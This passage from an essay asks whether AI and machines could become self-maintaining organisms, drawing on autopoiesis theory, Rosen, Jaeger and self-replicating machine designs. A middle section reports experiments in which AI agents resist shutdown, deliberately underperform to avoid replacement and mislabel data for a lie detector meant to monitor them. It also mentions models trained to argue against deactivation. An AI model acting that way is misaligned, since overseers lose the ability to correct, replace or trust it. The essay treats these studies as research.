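The next larger unit is the AI production stack, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from mines to repair crews. If an observer counts only the machinery as the system, a good deal of production already takes place inside it. For example, chips go into the machines that print chips, and steel goes into the excavators that dig iron ore. The main outside input is human work, which enters at nearly every stage.

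An observer could bring the workers inside the boundary too. But workers need food, houses and doctors, and someone has to raise and teach the people who will replace them. If the farms, hospitals and schools stay outside, the stack still gets the workers, its most versatile components, from outside. If they are included, the unit is no longer specific to AI, since farms and schools serve everyone. Most mines and steel mills are not specific to AI either, since they sell only a small part of their output to the chip industry. It is hard to find a natural place to stop before the boundary includes the whole industrial economy and all its people.

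At that scale, most production takes place inside the boundary. The economy makes its own machines, and the machines that make them. It grows food for the people who run it, and those people have children and train them. The outside inputs are mainly sunlight, air, water, ores, fuels, a tolerable climate and the activity of wild organisms, such as soil bacteria.

Even so, the economy is a doubtful case of autopoiesis. Its components don't form a boundary around it, so it would probably fail the fourth step of the six-step key, and its long chains of trade may be too indirect for closure of constraints. The warning about the flock also applies, since much of what looks like self-repair in an economy is done by people who would go on producing themselves in some other economy. But the economy clearly maintains itself in the ordinary sense, and has done so through wars and epidemics. The writers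 who see technology as a living whole usually mean a unit of about this size.

### Technology as an organism with people inside

Samuel Butler made an early case for the wider boundary in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which includes extracts from an imaginary treatise on machines. Its fictional author considers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He adds that a complicated machine is more like a city than a single individual, and that each part of a steam engine has its own "breeders", machines that make only that part.

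Butler was right that a thing can reproduce with help, and he anticipated the idea of a production stack in his remark about breeders. His comparison with clover is weaker, because a clover plant makes its own roots, leaves and seeds and the bee only carries the pollen, whereas people designed the steam engine, cast its parts and assembled them. Red clover does seem to need bees to produce seed. Charles Darwin reported in *On the Origin of Species* that 100 heads of red clover produced 2,700 seeds, while another 100 that he had protected from bees produced none.

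The American geologist Peter Haff called the larger system the technosphere. It consists of the world's networks of energy, transport, communication and administration, and includes people as parts. In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene* (2014), Haff argued that most individuals cannot significantly influence the technosphere, although most have to do some work that keeps it running. He also proposed that it must provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and function.

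Elias, a blogger, separates control from necessity in a similar way. Writers often define the "technological singularity" as the point at which technological growth escapes human control. Elias thinks this may already have happened, since society drives technology and nobody controls society. On this view, a clearer threshold would be the point at which allopoietic products become autopoietic, which has not happened yet. If everyone disappeared now, Elias writes, data centres would rust, factories would stop and driverless taxis would run low on charge, though "this might soon not be the case". In one possible future, people would belong to a superorganism that would struggle without them but that they would not control, like the microbes in a human gut.

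In *After The Human*, Taylor, a professor of religion at Columbia University, writes that neither people nor technologies can exist apart from each other. He compares them to termites and their nest, which some biologists treat as a single organism. The claim is plausible for technology in the broadest sense, since few people could survive without clothing, fire or tools. It is much less plausible for computers, because economies ran without them until the middle of the twentieth century. Losing them suddenly would be a disaster, and many people might die, but farms, workshops and families could in time rebuild a working economy, whereas data centres could not rebuild one without people.

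The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, applies the wider boundary to superintelligence. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in November 2025 in which he said that it already exists in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things that no individual can. He warned that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback "to maintain homeostasis", or a stable internal state. He gave the example of *kaizen*, a Japanese practice in which factory workers who received well-chosen information about the whole production process found ways to improve their own part of it. This doesn't show that only people can supply valuable feedback, and a data centre's control software already holds temperatures steady without them. Weyl also uses "superintelligence"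 in a different sense from the people who worry about it, and a corporation made up of humans is no evidence about what a superintelligent AI would need.

None of these accounts shows that machines could maintain themselves alone. A whole can have an ability that its parts lack, just as a human body maintains itself but a liver outside the body soon dies. The economy has maintained itself through machines and people working together, and its record would look the same whether people were indispensable or could one day be replaced. Widening the boundary therefore can't refute the critics of superintelligence scenarios, who are asking about the machines without the people.

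### What every organism needs from others

The critics' argument also has a weakness, because living things depend on others too. Donna Haraway, an American historian of science, writes in *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) that "nothing makes itself". She prefers the word "sympoiesis", or making-with, which the Canadian researcher Beth Dempster had proposed for systems that produce things collectively and do not make their own boundaries. One of Haraway's examples is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, whose light organ develops properly only if the young squid picks up a certain glowing bacterium from the sea.

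Maturana and Varela could accept the squid example, since they never said that an organism makes itself unaided. But Haraway's point does count against the argument that because AI needs others, it could never last without people. Squid, clover and people all need others. Whether a system could last without people depends on what kind of help it needs and whether that help would still be there if people were gone.

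This gives a usable criterion, which is whether each thing a system needs and cannot make is freely available in the environment or exists only because someone keeps doing skilled work. The criterion changes the classification of several cases already mentioned, and of the domesticated silk moth, which can no longer fly after thousands of years of breeding.

| System | What it needs from outside | Where this comes from | If people stopped working |
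|---|---|---|---|
| Red clover | Pollination | Wild bumblebees feeding themselves | It continues |
| Bobtail squid | Glowing bacteria | Seawater | It continues |
| Domesticated silk moth | Mulberry leaves, brought to the caterpillars | Silk farmers | It stops at once |
| AI production stack, counting only machinery | Metal ores | The ground | They remain, but nobody digs them up |
| AI production stack, counting only machinery | Repairs and new designs | Engineers and technicians | They stop, and the stack fails as parts wear out |

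Whether a system could outlast people is a separate question from whether it is autopoietic. A silk moth makes its own cells, as any insect does, yet its lineage would probably die out without farmers. Conversely, machines that were not autopoietic might keep themselves running for centuries on sunlight and ore. In the dispute over superintelligence, it is more useful to ask whether a system could outlast people than whether it counts as autopoietic.

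The environment supplies copper ore but not refined copper, so a self-maintaining system's own machines must be able to extract and refine the ore. A stock of spare parts can be treated as part of the environment only until it runs out. Some human work can also look like part of the environment. People would maintain an electricity grid for their own homes even if no data centre used it, so a data centre can draw on the grid much as a cow eats grass that would grow anyway. The difference shows only if the people are gone, because the grid, unlike the grass, depends on them.

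The criterion should also count only work for which the system has no substitute. Biologists distinguish obligate partners, which cannot live without each other, from facultative ones, which can live apart but do better together. A company that buys electricity because it is cheaper than running its own generators depends on the supplier only in the facultative sense. While the supply lasts, the two kinds of dependence can look identical to an observer. The fact that people now do a job for AI therefore does not show whether machines could take it over. That has to be settled separately for each job.

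## The argument that machines cannot be organisms, and the replies

It makes sense to go through the jobs one by one only if machines could in principle do all of them. Some biologists and philosophers think this is impossible, because they see a difference in kind between organisms and machines that no amount of engineering would remove. Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, turns this view into a case against superintelligence. His reasoning runs as follows:

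1. An organism manufactures itself, which is what makes it autopoietic.
2. An algorithm does not. People supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on.
3. An organism's first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm has no such drive.
4. Without a drive of its own, an algorithm can only pursue goals that others set, so it is not an agent.
5. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals. Algorithms therefore cannot have it, and artificial superintelligence is "an unrealistic myth".

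Jaeger is more cautious in most of the paper than in that last phrase. He calls general AI extremely unlikely within the present framework of AI research, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. He still wants people to worry about what today's narrow AI tools do to human behaviour.

### Rosen's loop

Jaeger's account of self-manufacture draws on closure of constraints and on work that Robert Rosen began publishing in 1958. Rosen borrowed two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. When a carpenter makes a table, the wood is the material cause and the carpenter is the efficient cause. When an enzyme in a cell turns sugar into another molecule, the sugar is a material cause of that molecule and the enzyme is the efficient cause. An organism can take in materials from outside, but Rosen held that all its efficient causes must come from within. He called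 this closure to efficient causation.

His model has three parts, each of which makes something:

- f(a) = b. Metabolism, f, turns raw material a into a product b.
- Φ(b) = f. Repair, Φ, uses b to make new metabolic machinery.
- β(f) = Φ. Replication, β, uses f to make new repair machinery.

To explain what makes β, Rosen argued that b can determine it, so β need not be an extra part. Each possible repair system would make some metabolism from b, which gives a map from repair systems to metabolisms. If no two repair systems would make the same metabolism from b, the map can be reversed to lead from f back to Φ. The reversed map is β, so the loop needs no outside maker.

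That "if" is a severe condition, and *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) counts it as one of the model's two main problems. The other is that Rosen relied on the idea that each gene makes one enzyme, which turned out to be too simple. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) accepts that one can construct systems of this type in which the components all repair one another. But it finds that β does not follow from the design, and recommends treating β's existence as a postulate about living things. The model therefore describes what closure would be but can't show that machines lack it.

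Rosen also held that no model of closure to efficient causation is simulable. He called a process simulable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, could work out its result in a finite number of steps. The difficulty is self-reference, since a machine that works through functions in sequence needs Φ to get f and f to get Φ. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend a strong version of this claim and credit Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie with completing the proof. They say that closure is all or nothing, so adding parts to a machine never brings it any closer, just as approximating a curve with shorter and shorter straight lines never makes the curve straight.

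Others have found ways to write the loop for a computer. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a version of Rosen's equations in lambda calculus, a formal language in which a function can take other functions, or even itself, as input. Lambda calculus and Turing machines can compute the same things, so this counts against Rosen. Jaeger concedes that programs can emulate autopoiesis at some level, although he expects every such simulation to leave something out. López-Díaz and colleagues model a related system as a group of automata that exchange messages, in which each catalyst counts its uses and "dies" after a set number. They still call life "hypercomputational", meaning beyond the reach of a Turing machine. It's hard to see why, because an ordinary computer can simulate any finite group of ordinary automata.

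### A program and the machinery it controls

If Rosen was right that no program can fully simulate a cell, a simulated organism would lack something that a real one has. It wouldn't follow that no artefact can produce itself, because a self-maintaining industry would not be a simulation. Its programs would control physical equipment, such as refineries that produce copper.

Even defenders of the claim that machines cannot be organisms allow that non-biological systems might share some properties of organisms. Bishop and Nasuto argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness, but they allow that a non-biological system with the right physical organisation might be conscious. *Integral Biomathics* quotes a warning from Rosen's *Life Itself* that inanimate systems can show any property an organism has.

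Jaeger doesn't think that putting the algorithm into a robot would help. Engineers deliberately isolate software from hardware so that one computer can run any program. In a cell the two are inseparable. DNA codes for the enzymes that read DNA, and those enzymes work only after they have folded into shape, in a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains and no gene specifies. A robot's software acts through motors that somebody else built. He writes that an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware to escape this dependence. He thinks it would need its own goals, a kind of computing that does not separate software from hardware, and more adaptable materials than engineers now have.

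The first two requirements are doubtful. In every chip factory, software already controls the machines that make the chips on which later software runs. People complete the cycle by designing, supplying and repairing the factory, but the programs do their part without goals of their own or a new kind of computing. Keeping software separate from hardware may even be an advantage, because the same type of processor can then control thousands of different machines. Jaeger describes how cells maintain themselves but doesn't show that theirs is the only way.

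He also compares algorithms with whole organisms, but the counterpart of an algorithm is a genome. A strand of DNA in a test tube makes nothing and pursues no goals either. A fair comparison would set a whole organism against a physical system that includes both programs and the machinery they control.

### Does ordering a part count as making it?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes such a system in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2026), a response to the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that AI could be conscious partly because AI systems are not autopoietic. Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge runs low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart without power. When part of its leg fails, it orders a new one, scans it for compatibility, ejects the damaged part and fits the replacement. It has three processors,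 and if one breaks down, the other two run the robot until a new one arrives. Sensors inside its plastic shell check for light coming in through cracks. If an autopoietic system must also repel intruders, people could send the robot fake parts that would ruin it, and it would have to learn to reject them.

Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building such a robot with standard tools, and calls the result minimally autopoietic. He answers the objection that the robot doesn't produce its own parts by pointing out that humans need vitamins and amino acids they cannot make, and sometimes order them online. The robot could also do some manufacturing, such as joining three delivered pieces into a leg.

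This robot fails the six-step key, like the two-armed robot that fits motors from a factory, because ordering a part is not producing it. The comparison with food fails here, as it did for self-copying language models, because a body turns amino acids into its own working parts, whereas the robot's processor arrives ready to work. Joining three pieces into a leg is a small step towards production, since the robot arranges the pieces but does not make them. It could go further by casting the pieces, then by refining the metal, and nothing in the example suggests that such steps would become impossible at some point.

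Schwitzgebel adds that one could make a case that even his desktop computer is autopoietic, since it repels viruses and sometimes leads him to have new parts installed. That stretches the concept too far, because a broken stained-glass window also leads its owners to replace the panes. His more general point, that autopoiesis does not require biological material, is sound and agrees with Maturana and Varela.

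### Having something to lose

Jaeger next moves from self-manufacture to purpose, using an argument from Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about organisms in the 1960s. A living cell must work to stay far from chemical equilibrium, and if it stopped, it would drift towards equilibrium and die. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The cell is free because its form outlasts any particular matter in it, and needy because it must keep finding more. Since it can fail, some things are good for it and others are bad. Running out of sugar is bad for a bacterium whether or not anyone is watching, whereas weathering is not bad for a stone.

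The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that autopoiesis, if it is all or nothing, separates living cells from dead ones but does not explain why a starving cell is worse off than a well-fed one. He therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is moving towards the limits of what it can survive and to act to turn back. He also defined precariousness as a condition in which each process in the network would run down without the others. On this view, a system has purposes of its own only if its activity keeps it from falling apart.

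Language models do not meet this condition. Jaeger notes that people can store a model, erase it and reload it without affecting how it performs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses research that found internal states resembling emotions in language models, including states that track how well a task is going, but points out that failing a coding test does not threaten the model's existence. *Robots* (2022) states that organisms, unlike computers, need things.

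This describes how engineers build computers now. The same essay also suggests that robots with needs would look for energy and try to repair themselves. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness as a condition that engineers can build into a machine and inspect, and says that two existing families of artificial agents already have it. Critics could object that a limit chosen by a designer gives a machine no real stake. But physical machines also have a limit that no designer chose, because their processors and motors wear out. Present-day computers do nothing themselves to delay this wear.

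Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, applies the point to the fear that robots might take over. He argues that AI research has overwhelmingly aimed to make tools for people, and that such tools have no agency or motivations of their own ("the robots could not care less"). He concludes that any risk is the fault of human users.

People who worry about superintelligence could agree with that last remark. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) explains that their argument is about indifference, not malevolence. For example, a builder can drain a pond without having anything against the frogs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the same premise as Harvey but reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, he thought that an artificial consciousness would be indifferent to human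 values because it could not die as people do. The article replies that immortality need not put a machine at odds with people, and might even make it better at thinking about future generations. Given these conflicting arguments, it seems hard to judge how dangerous a machine would be from whether it can die.

### A derived reason to keep running

A system might resist being switched off without having any stake in its own existence. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental succession* recounts how the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. For example, a program with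 the goal of running a warehouse for a year will fail if someone turns it off in March.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two mathematical results that make the argument more exact. Turner and others proved in 2021 that if shutdown is a state with no way out, avoiding it is the best policy on average for most reward functions (rules that score outcomes). For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others within reach. If the ten outcomes are scored at random, shutdown scores highest only one time in ten.

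The other result, published by Hadfield-Menell and others in 2017, concerns a machine that can act at once or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 5, because a person who judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the person wrongly switches it off one time in ten. Acting is worth 10 and waiting only 9, so the machine has an incentive to disable the switch.

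Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that an algorithm feels a pull, as a hungry animal does. She is right about the word, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar point in reply to critics who say that an AI must care about something to have goals. It argues that an AI can have goals and carry them out without caring in the ordinary sense.

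A derived reason to keep running still differs from the drive Jaeger has in mind, because it disappears whenever stopping would serve the goal better, for instance if a more capable program could take over the warehouse. But survival may be a means to an end for organisms too. *Instrumental succession* takes reproduction to be the final goal that all organisms share. Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most cases of self-sacrifice by the benefit to offspring and relatives, which fits poorly with his claim that an organism's primary goal is to stay alive.

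The mathematical results are about idealised agents that always choose the best action for a fixed goal. Language models may not work like that, so researchers need experiments to find out how they behave.

### Tests of self-preserving behaviour

Several research groups have tested AI models in situations where completing a task or following an instruction conflicted with staying in operation. In one series, models had a task to finish and a way to interfere with a mechanism that would shut them down. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance reached 97% even under explicit instructions not to interfere. In another test, models judged a software upgrade, sometimes playing the system in use and sometimes its possible replacement. A model showed bias when it invented switching costs in the first role and dismissed the same costs in the second.

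Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026, using 142 scenarios that they wrote or reviewed. In each, a simulated human leaves an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, hand its work to a replacement or report its own error. The agent can use simulated software tools for up to 20 turns. They counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent resisted or stalled when someone wanted to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it, whatever its motive. A language model judged the behaviour, and fixed rules checked the record of tool use for the necessary step.

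Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. In 70% of those cases, the step the human needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Requests to give up access or computing power produced the most resistance, at 69%. In the 12 scenarios the researchers varied systematically, replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode cut the share of episodes in which an agent blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%.

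They also built pairs of scenarios that differ mainly in who or what would bear the cost:

| Task | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's replacement and deletion: wrong answers on purpose in 24% of episodes | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent: mislabels deceptive transcripts in 21% | It will monitor another agent or an employee: 7% |
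| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | Nothing else is at stake: self-preservation in 10% | The memory holds a free clinic's only copy of its notes: 54% |
| Carry out a cost cut | The cut removes the agent: 51% | The cut removes an ordinary tool: 64% |

The agent's own fate made a clear difference in the first two pairs, but it did not explain the behaviour in the others, where agents resisted at least as much when a clinic's records or an ordinary tool was at stake. The overall rate also depends on a generous definition. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human, which a cautious assistant might reasonably do. One model played all the simulated humans, who stayed silent after handing over the decision, so the test shows little about how agents respond when a person insists.

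Developers can also train models to behave this way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that argue against shutdown because it would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Each example was a single exchange, but the trained models also argued the same way in longer conversations about replacement and deactivation.

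None of the models in these tests has a metabolism or does anything to maintain its hardware. A system can therefore resist shutdown without a precarious existence, whether or not such an existence is necessary for having purposes. The tests do not show whether a model that avoided shutdown could keep its computer working afterwards.

### Zebra mussels or tools?

Whether any of this makes an AI system an agent depends on the definition. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) quotes a standard AI textbook that defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts in an environment. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent by its internal architecture. Jaeger requires more, because he thinks an algorithm always acts on somebody else's behalf. But a soldier who carries out a general's orders is still an agent. Jaeger could answer that the soldier can refuse. The AI agents that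 blocked the shutdown in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were not refusing in Jaeger's sense, though the distinction would make little practical difference to someone waiting for the shutdown.

In 2025 the journal *Organisms* published an exchange centred on the biological definition, in articles that had first appeared in 2019. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, thinks an explosion of intelligence is biologically implausible, but he doesn't find this reassuring. He argues that intelligence does not motivate behaviour, and that evolution produced agency long before intelligence. Bacteria and slime moulds harness energy, maintain themselves and reproduce without thought. He fears that "biodigital agents", machines that could do the same, could spread like smallpox or zebra mussels, an invasive species, and cause widespread harm even if they remained quite stupid.

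His case that they could arise soon is weak. He cites a simple robot from 1998 that learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, and programs modelled on bees and slime moulds, but none of these made any of its own parts. He mainly proposes an engineering standard that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, backed by energy audits to detect agency that has emerged unnoticed. This standard would cover a solar-powered garden light but miss a data centre connected to the grid. A rule about making parts would address his worry better, because energy is easier for a machine to obtain than spare parts.

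The biologists Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein replied that only cells are capable even of minimal agency. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, agree with Hossaini that an agent must maintain itself, and they add that it must act on its surroundings for its own benefit, by its own norms. They give several reasons for thinking that machines are unlikely to do this:

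- Organisms come only from earlier organisms, so they have a history. A flame does not, because it can start spontaneously.
- The functions of a cell are inseparable from its materials, whereas a hammer can be made of almost anything hard.
- An AI system could not maintain itself, reproduce or generate its own hardware.
- It would be unclear whether the machine or its maker judges whether the machine's actions succeed.

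The point about history is true of every organism alive today but cannot be a requirement for all life, or the first organisms could not have existed. The point about materials generalises from the only known examples, and Maturana and Varela would have rejected it. The claim that AI could never generate its own hardware would be decisive if true, but Soto and Sonnenschein assert it without arguing for it. In Di Paolo's terms, the answer to their last question is that if a machine's continued existence depended on what it did, its failures would be bad for it whatever its maker thought. Soto and Sonnenschein say "unlikely" rather than "impossible", and conclude that the pressing problem is what people do with AI.

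In the same exchange, Noble and Noble (2025) argue in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* that machines lack a different feature of organisms, the ability to harness chance. Organisms do this at every level, from the channels in a cell's membrane to social decisions, and their choices are more like poker than chess. An algorithm that uses random numbers does not harness chance in this way. Still, they want governments to regulate research that might cross the threshold by accident, which suggests they think a machine could cross it.

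### General intelligence without self-production

Developments in AI could most easily undermine the last step in Jaeger's argument. Jaeger lists seven abilities that general intelligence must include. He thinks formal methods can capture reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but not common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity or finding new ways to represent knowledge. He argues that algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem has a defined starting point, a target and a finite set of routes between them. Organisms live in a "large world" and must first work out what is relevant. A bacterium can tell food from poison, whereas AI researchers had, in his view, made very little progress on relevance in 70 years.

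In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, followed in November, also found with AI. Jaeger had already listed long mathematical proofs among the well-defined tasks at which algorithms beat people, so these results do not flatly contradict him, but they fit his description of a small world badly. Although checking a proof is routine, finding one is not a search through a finite set of routes, because a proof can be of any length and generations of mathematicians had failed to see which ideas were relevant. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working from instructions that leave much unstated.

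No AI system that did any of this makes or repairs its own chips, so these systems became highly capable without producing themselves. Jaeger's argument works only if high capability and self-production occur together. Hintze reports an argument by another critic, De Collibus, that suggests why they might not. Living things evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so on this view a model's fluency is no evidence that it is alive. If life and intelligence are separate in this way, we also can't infer what a model can do from the fact that it isn't alive.

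Jaeger can still say that these systems have no goals of their own and that the word "intelligence" should be kept for systems that have them. That would not make superintelligence a myth in the sense that matters to the dispute, which is outperforming the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could do that while pursuing goals that someone else gave it.

Jaeger has a stronger case on the physical side. He expects algorithms to remain confined to symbols for the foreseeable future and to rely on people for their effects on the world. As a general statement this is already false, since software steers cars and runs factory equipment. But no AI system yet makes the equipment it runs on without human help, and he may be right that engineers lack suitable materials for it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers have been trying to find out how much of their own machinery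 machines can make.

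## Machines that build machines

The earliest objections to machines that build machines were logical and would have applied even with perfect materials. One was that machines seem able to build only machines simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and cars cannot build the assembly line that makes them. The other was that a machine that copies itself seems to need a complete description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would also have to describe itself, which leads to an infinite regress.

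### Von Neumann's constructor

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949. Arthur Burks edited them after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts come in about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and tools that weld and cut. A tape can hold a coded description of any machine made from them. The self-copying machine has three working units and a tape:

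- The constructor (A) reads the description of a machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
- The copier (B) duplicates any tape, whatever the tape describes.
- The controller (C) switches A and B on in turn, joins a finished machine to a tape and cuts the pair loose.
- The tape describes A, B and C.

Copying takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the copier, which turns the one tape into three.
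2. The controller starts the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C and uses up one tape.
3. The controller attaches one of the two remaining tapes to the new machine and cuts it loose. There are now two complete machines, each with a tape.

In von Neumann's own version, the copier makes only two tapes, which leaves the parent without one. Burks supplied the correction in a note.

The regress never starts, because the tape describes only A, B and C, not itself. The copier duplicates the tape for the new machine without interpreting it. Freitas and Merkle (2004) explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the scheme avoids the paradox because the machine uses the tape both as instructions to follow and as symbols to copy. A cell uses its DNA in the same two ways, and von Neumann worked out the scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also denied that his argument was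 circular, since he had specified units that could handle any machine before he chose A, B and C as the machine to build.

Von Neumann replied that the objection about complexity holds only for machines below a certain size. These can build only machines simpler than themselves, but a machine with enough parts (he guessed millions, if the parts are simple) can build its equal or something more complicated. Changes can also pass to later generations. If the tape describes an additional device, D, a random change in that section gives every descendant a different D, whereas a change in the sections for A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

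The scheme shows that self-copying machines are logically possible, but not that anyone can build one, because it assumes ready-made parts and von Neumann left energy out of his first design. He admitted that the assumption about parts threw "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also warned that if the parts are too elaborate, nothing is left to explain. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete.

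Unlike a cell, which rebuilds itself continuously, von Neumann's machine copies itself once from supplied parts and leaves its own parts as they were. If its welding tool breaks, nothing in the scheme replaces it. A machine that can build all its own parts could in principle build spares, but it would also have to find the fault and fit the spare while partly broken. Even without repair, a line of machines could continue if each one finished a working copy before it failed.

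### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara took up the half of the problem that von Neumann had set aside. It designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. A 100-tonne "seed" would land, spend a year setting itself up, and then produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy. Robots would strip-mine the surrounding soil, chemical plants would extract the elements, and other machines would cast, cut and assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells. The seed would cover a disc 120 metres across and draw about 1.7 megawatts.

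The seed mass and the replication time were starting assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly deliver that much and because some subsystems could not shrink much further. It then estimated the mass of each subsystem, which gave totals of 63 to 146 tonnes. These estimates make the design look plausible, but they are far from a tested plan.

Parts closure is the share of its own parts that a machine system can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90–96% closure. The studies called the remaining 4–10% "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that a body needs in small quantities but cannot make. Freitas and Merkle report that the lunar factory's designers were aiming for 100%, including the chips, although people sometimes attach the lower percentages to it. (Robert Freitas also co-edited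 the NASA report.) Ellery (2016), in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, sets the same 100% standard and points out that the factory must also make every tool it needs to make its parts.

The NASA team did not show that its design reached 100%. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the report, explains that a proof would require a list of every part in the factory, which would probably take tens of thousands of hours to compile and check. The team instead argued that most machines consist of common parts such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes, and that four processes could make most of these: casting in plaster moulds, depositing metal vapour, extrusion, and cutting with lasers. At an average of 0.1 kilograms per part, the seed would contain about a million parts, and the casting robot would have 30 seconds to prepare the mould for each.

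Reaching 100% is hard because each machine added to fill a gap contains parts of its own. Suppose a design has 1,000 types of part that it cannot make. If the machines that make them introduce 500 new types, the machines for those introduce 250, and so on, the list stops growing at 2,000. If each type requires, on average, at least one further new type, the list never ends. NASA cited the industrial economy as evidence that the list does end, since the world's machines include all the machines that make machines. But people run that economy, and NASA conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

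A factory with a high degree of closure for one product may also have little for another. Freitas and Merkle describe Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car, but did not make copies of itself.

The NASA report distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has information closure if it can direct all its own work. The lunar factory could have been run by remote control from Earth, in which case it would have lacked information closure even if it made all its own parts. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that information closure is possible. That is weak evidence, because a virus only has to copy its code, whereas a factory's control system would also have to detect a worn bearing and arrange for a new one.

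### Printers, modular robots and a plan in stages

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine on Earth is RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started developing in Britain in 2005. It prints many of the plastic parts for another RepRap. Project Dyson, a space-engineering website, puts RepRap's closure (the share of itself that it can make) at about 50%, but counts only structural parts, so the figure is a rough guide at best. The motors and electronics come from ordinary suppliers, and a person assembles the printer.

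*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular robot "seal" made of five identical modules. A human operator steered it towards five loose modules nearby, and magnets joined each one to its body. The added modules then folded into a second seal and broke away, and the new seal could make turns by itself. A three-module robot did the same. Each design succeeded once, and nobody has yet tested whether the copies can make copies of their own. Earlier self-replicating electromechanical robots had mostly worked in simulation or in carefully arranged surroundings.

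By von Neumann's standard, the seal's parts are much too elaborate, because each module already contains a battery, a computer and two motors. The parent also has no description to copy for its offspring, and the operator decides where it goes. No machine has yet both made and assembled all the parts of its own body. The seal can only do the assembly, and RepRap can only make parts.

Repair between robots is no further along. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a review of what settlements in space would need, cites no demonstration of a robot fleet that maintains itself. Turyshev proposes a trial in which two robots each restore the other after deliberate faults, including a loss of communication. He calculates that if each robot fails once in five years, cutting repair time from 48 hours to 6 makes simultaneous breakdowns eight times rarer. But if a shared fault, such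 as a software error, also disables both once in a thousand years, simultaneous breakdowns become only 1.36 times rarer. Robots that share software and a charging station are therefore a poor substitute for an outside repair crew.

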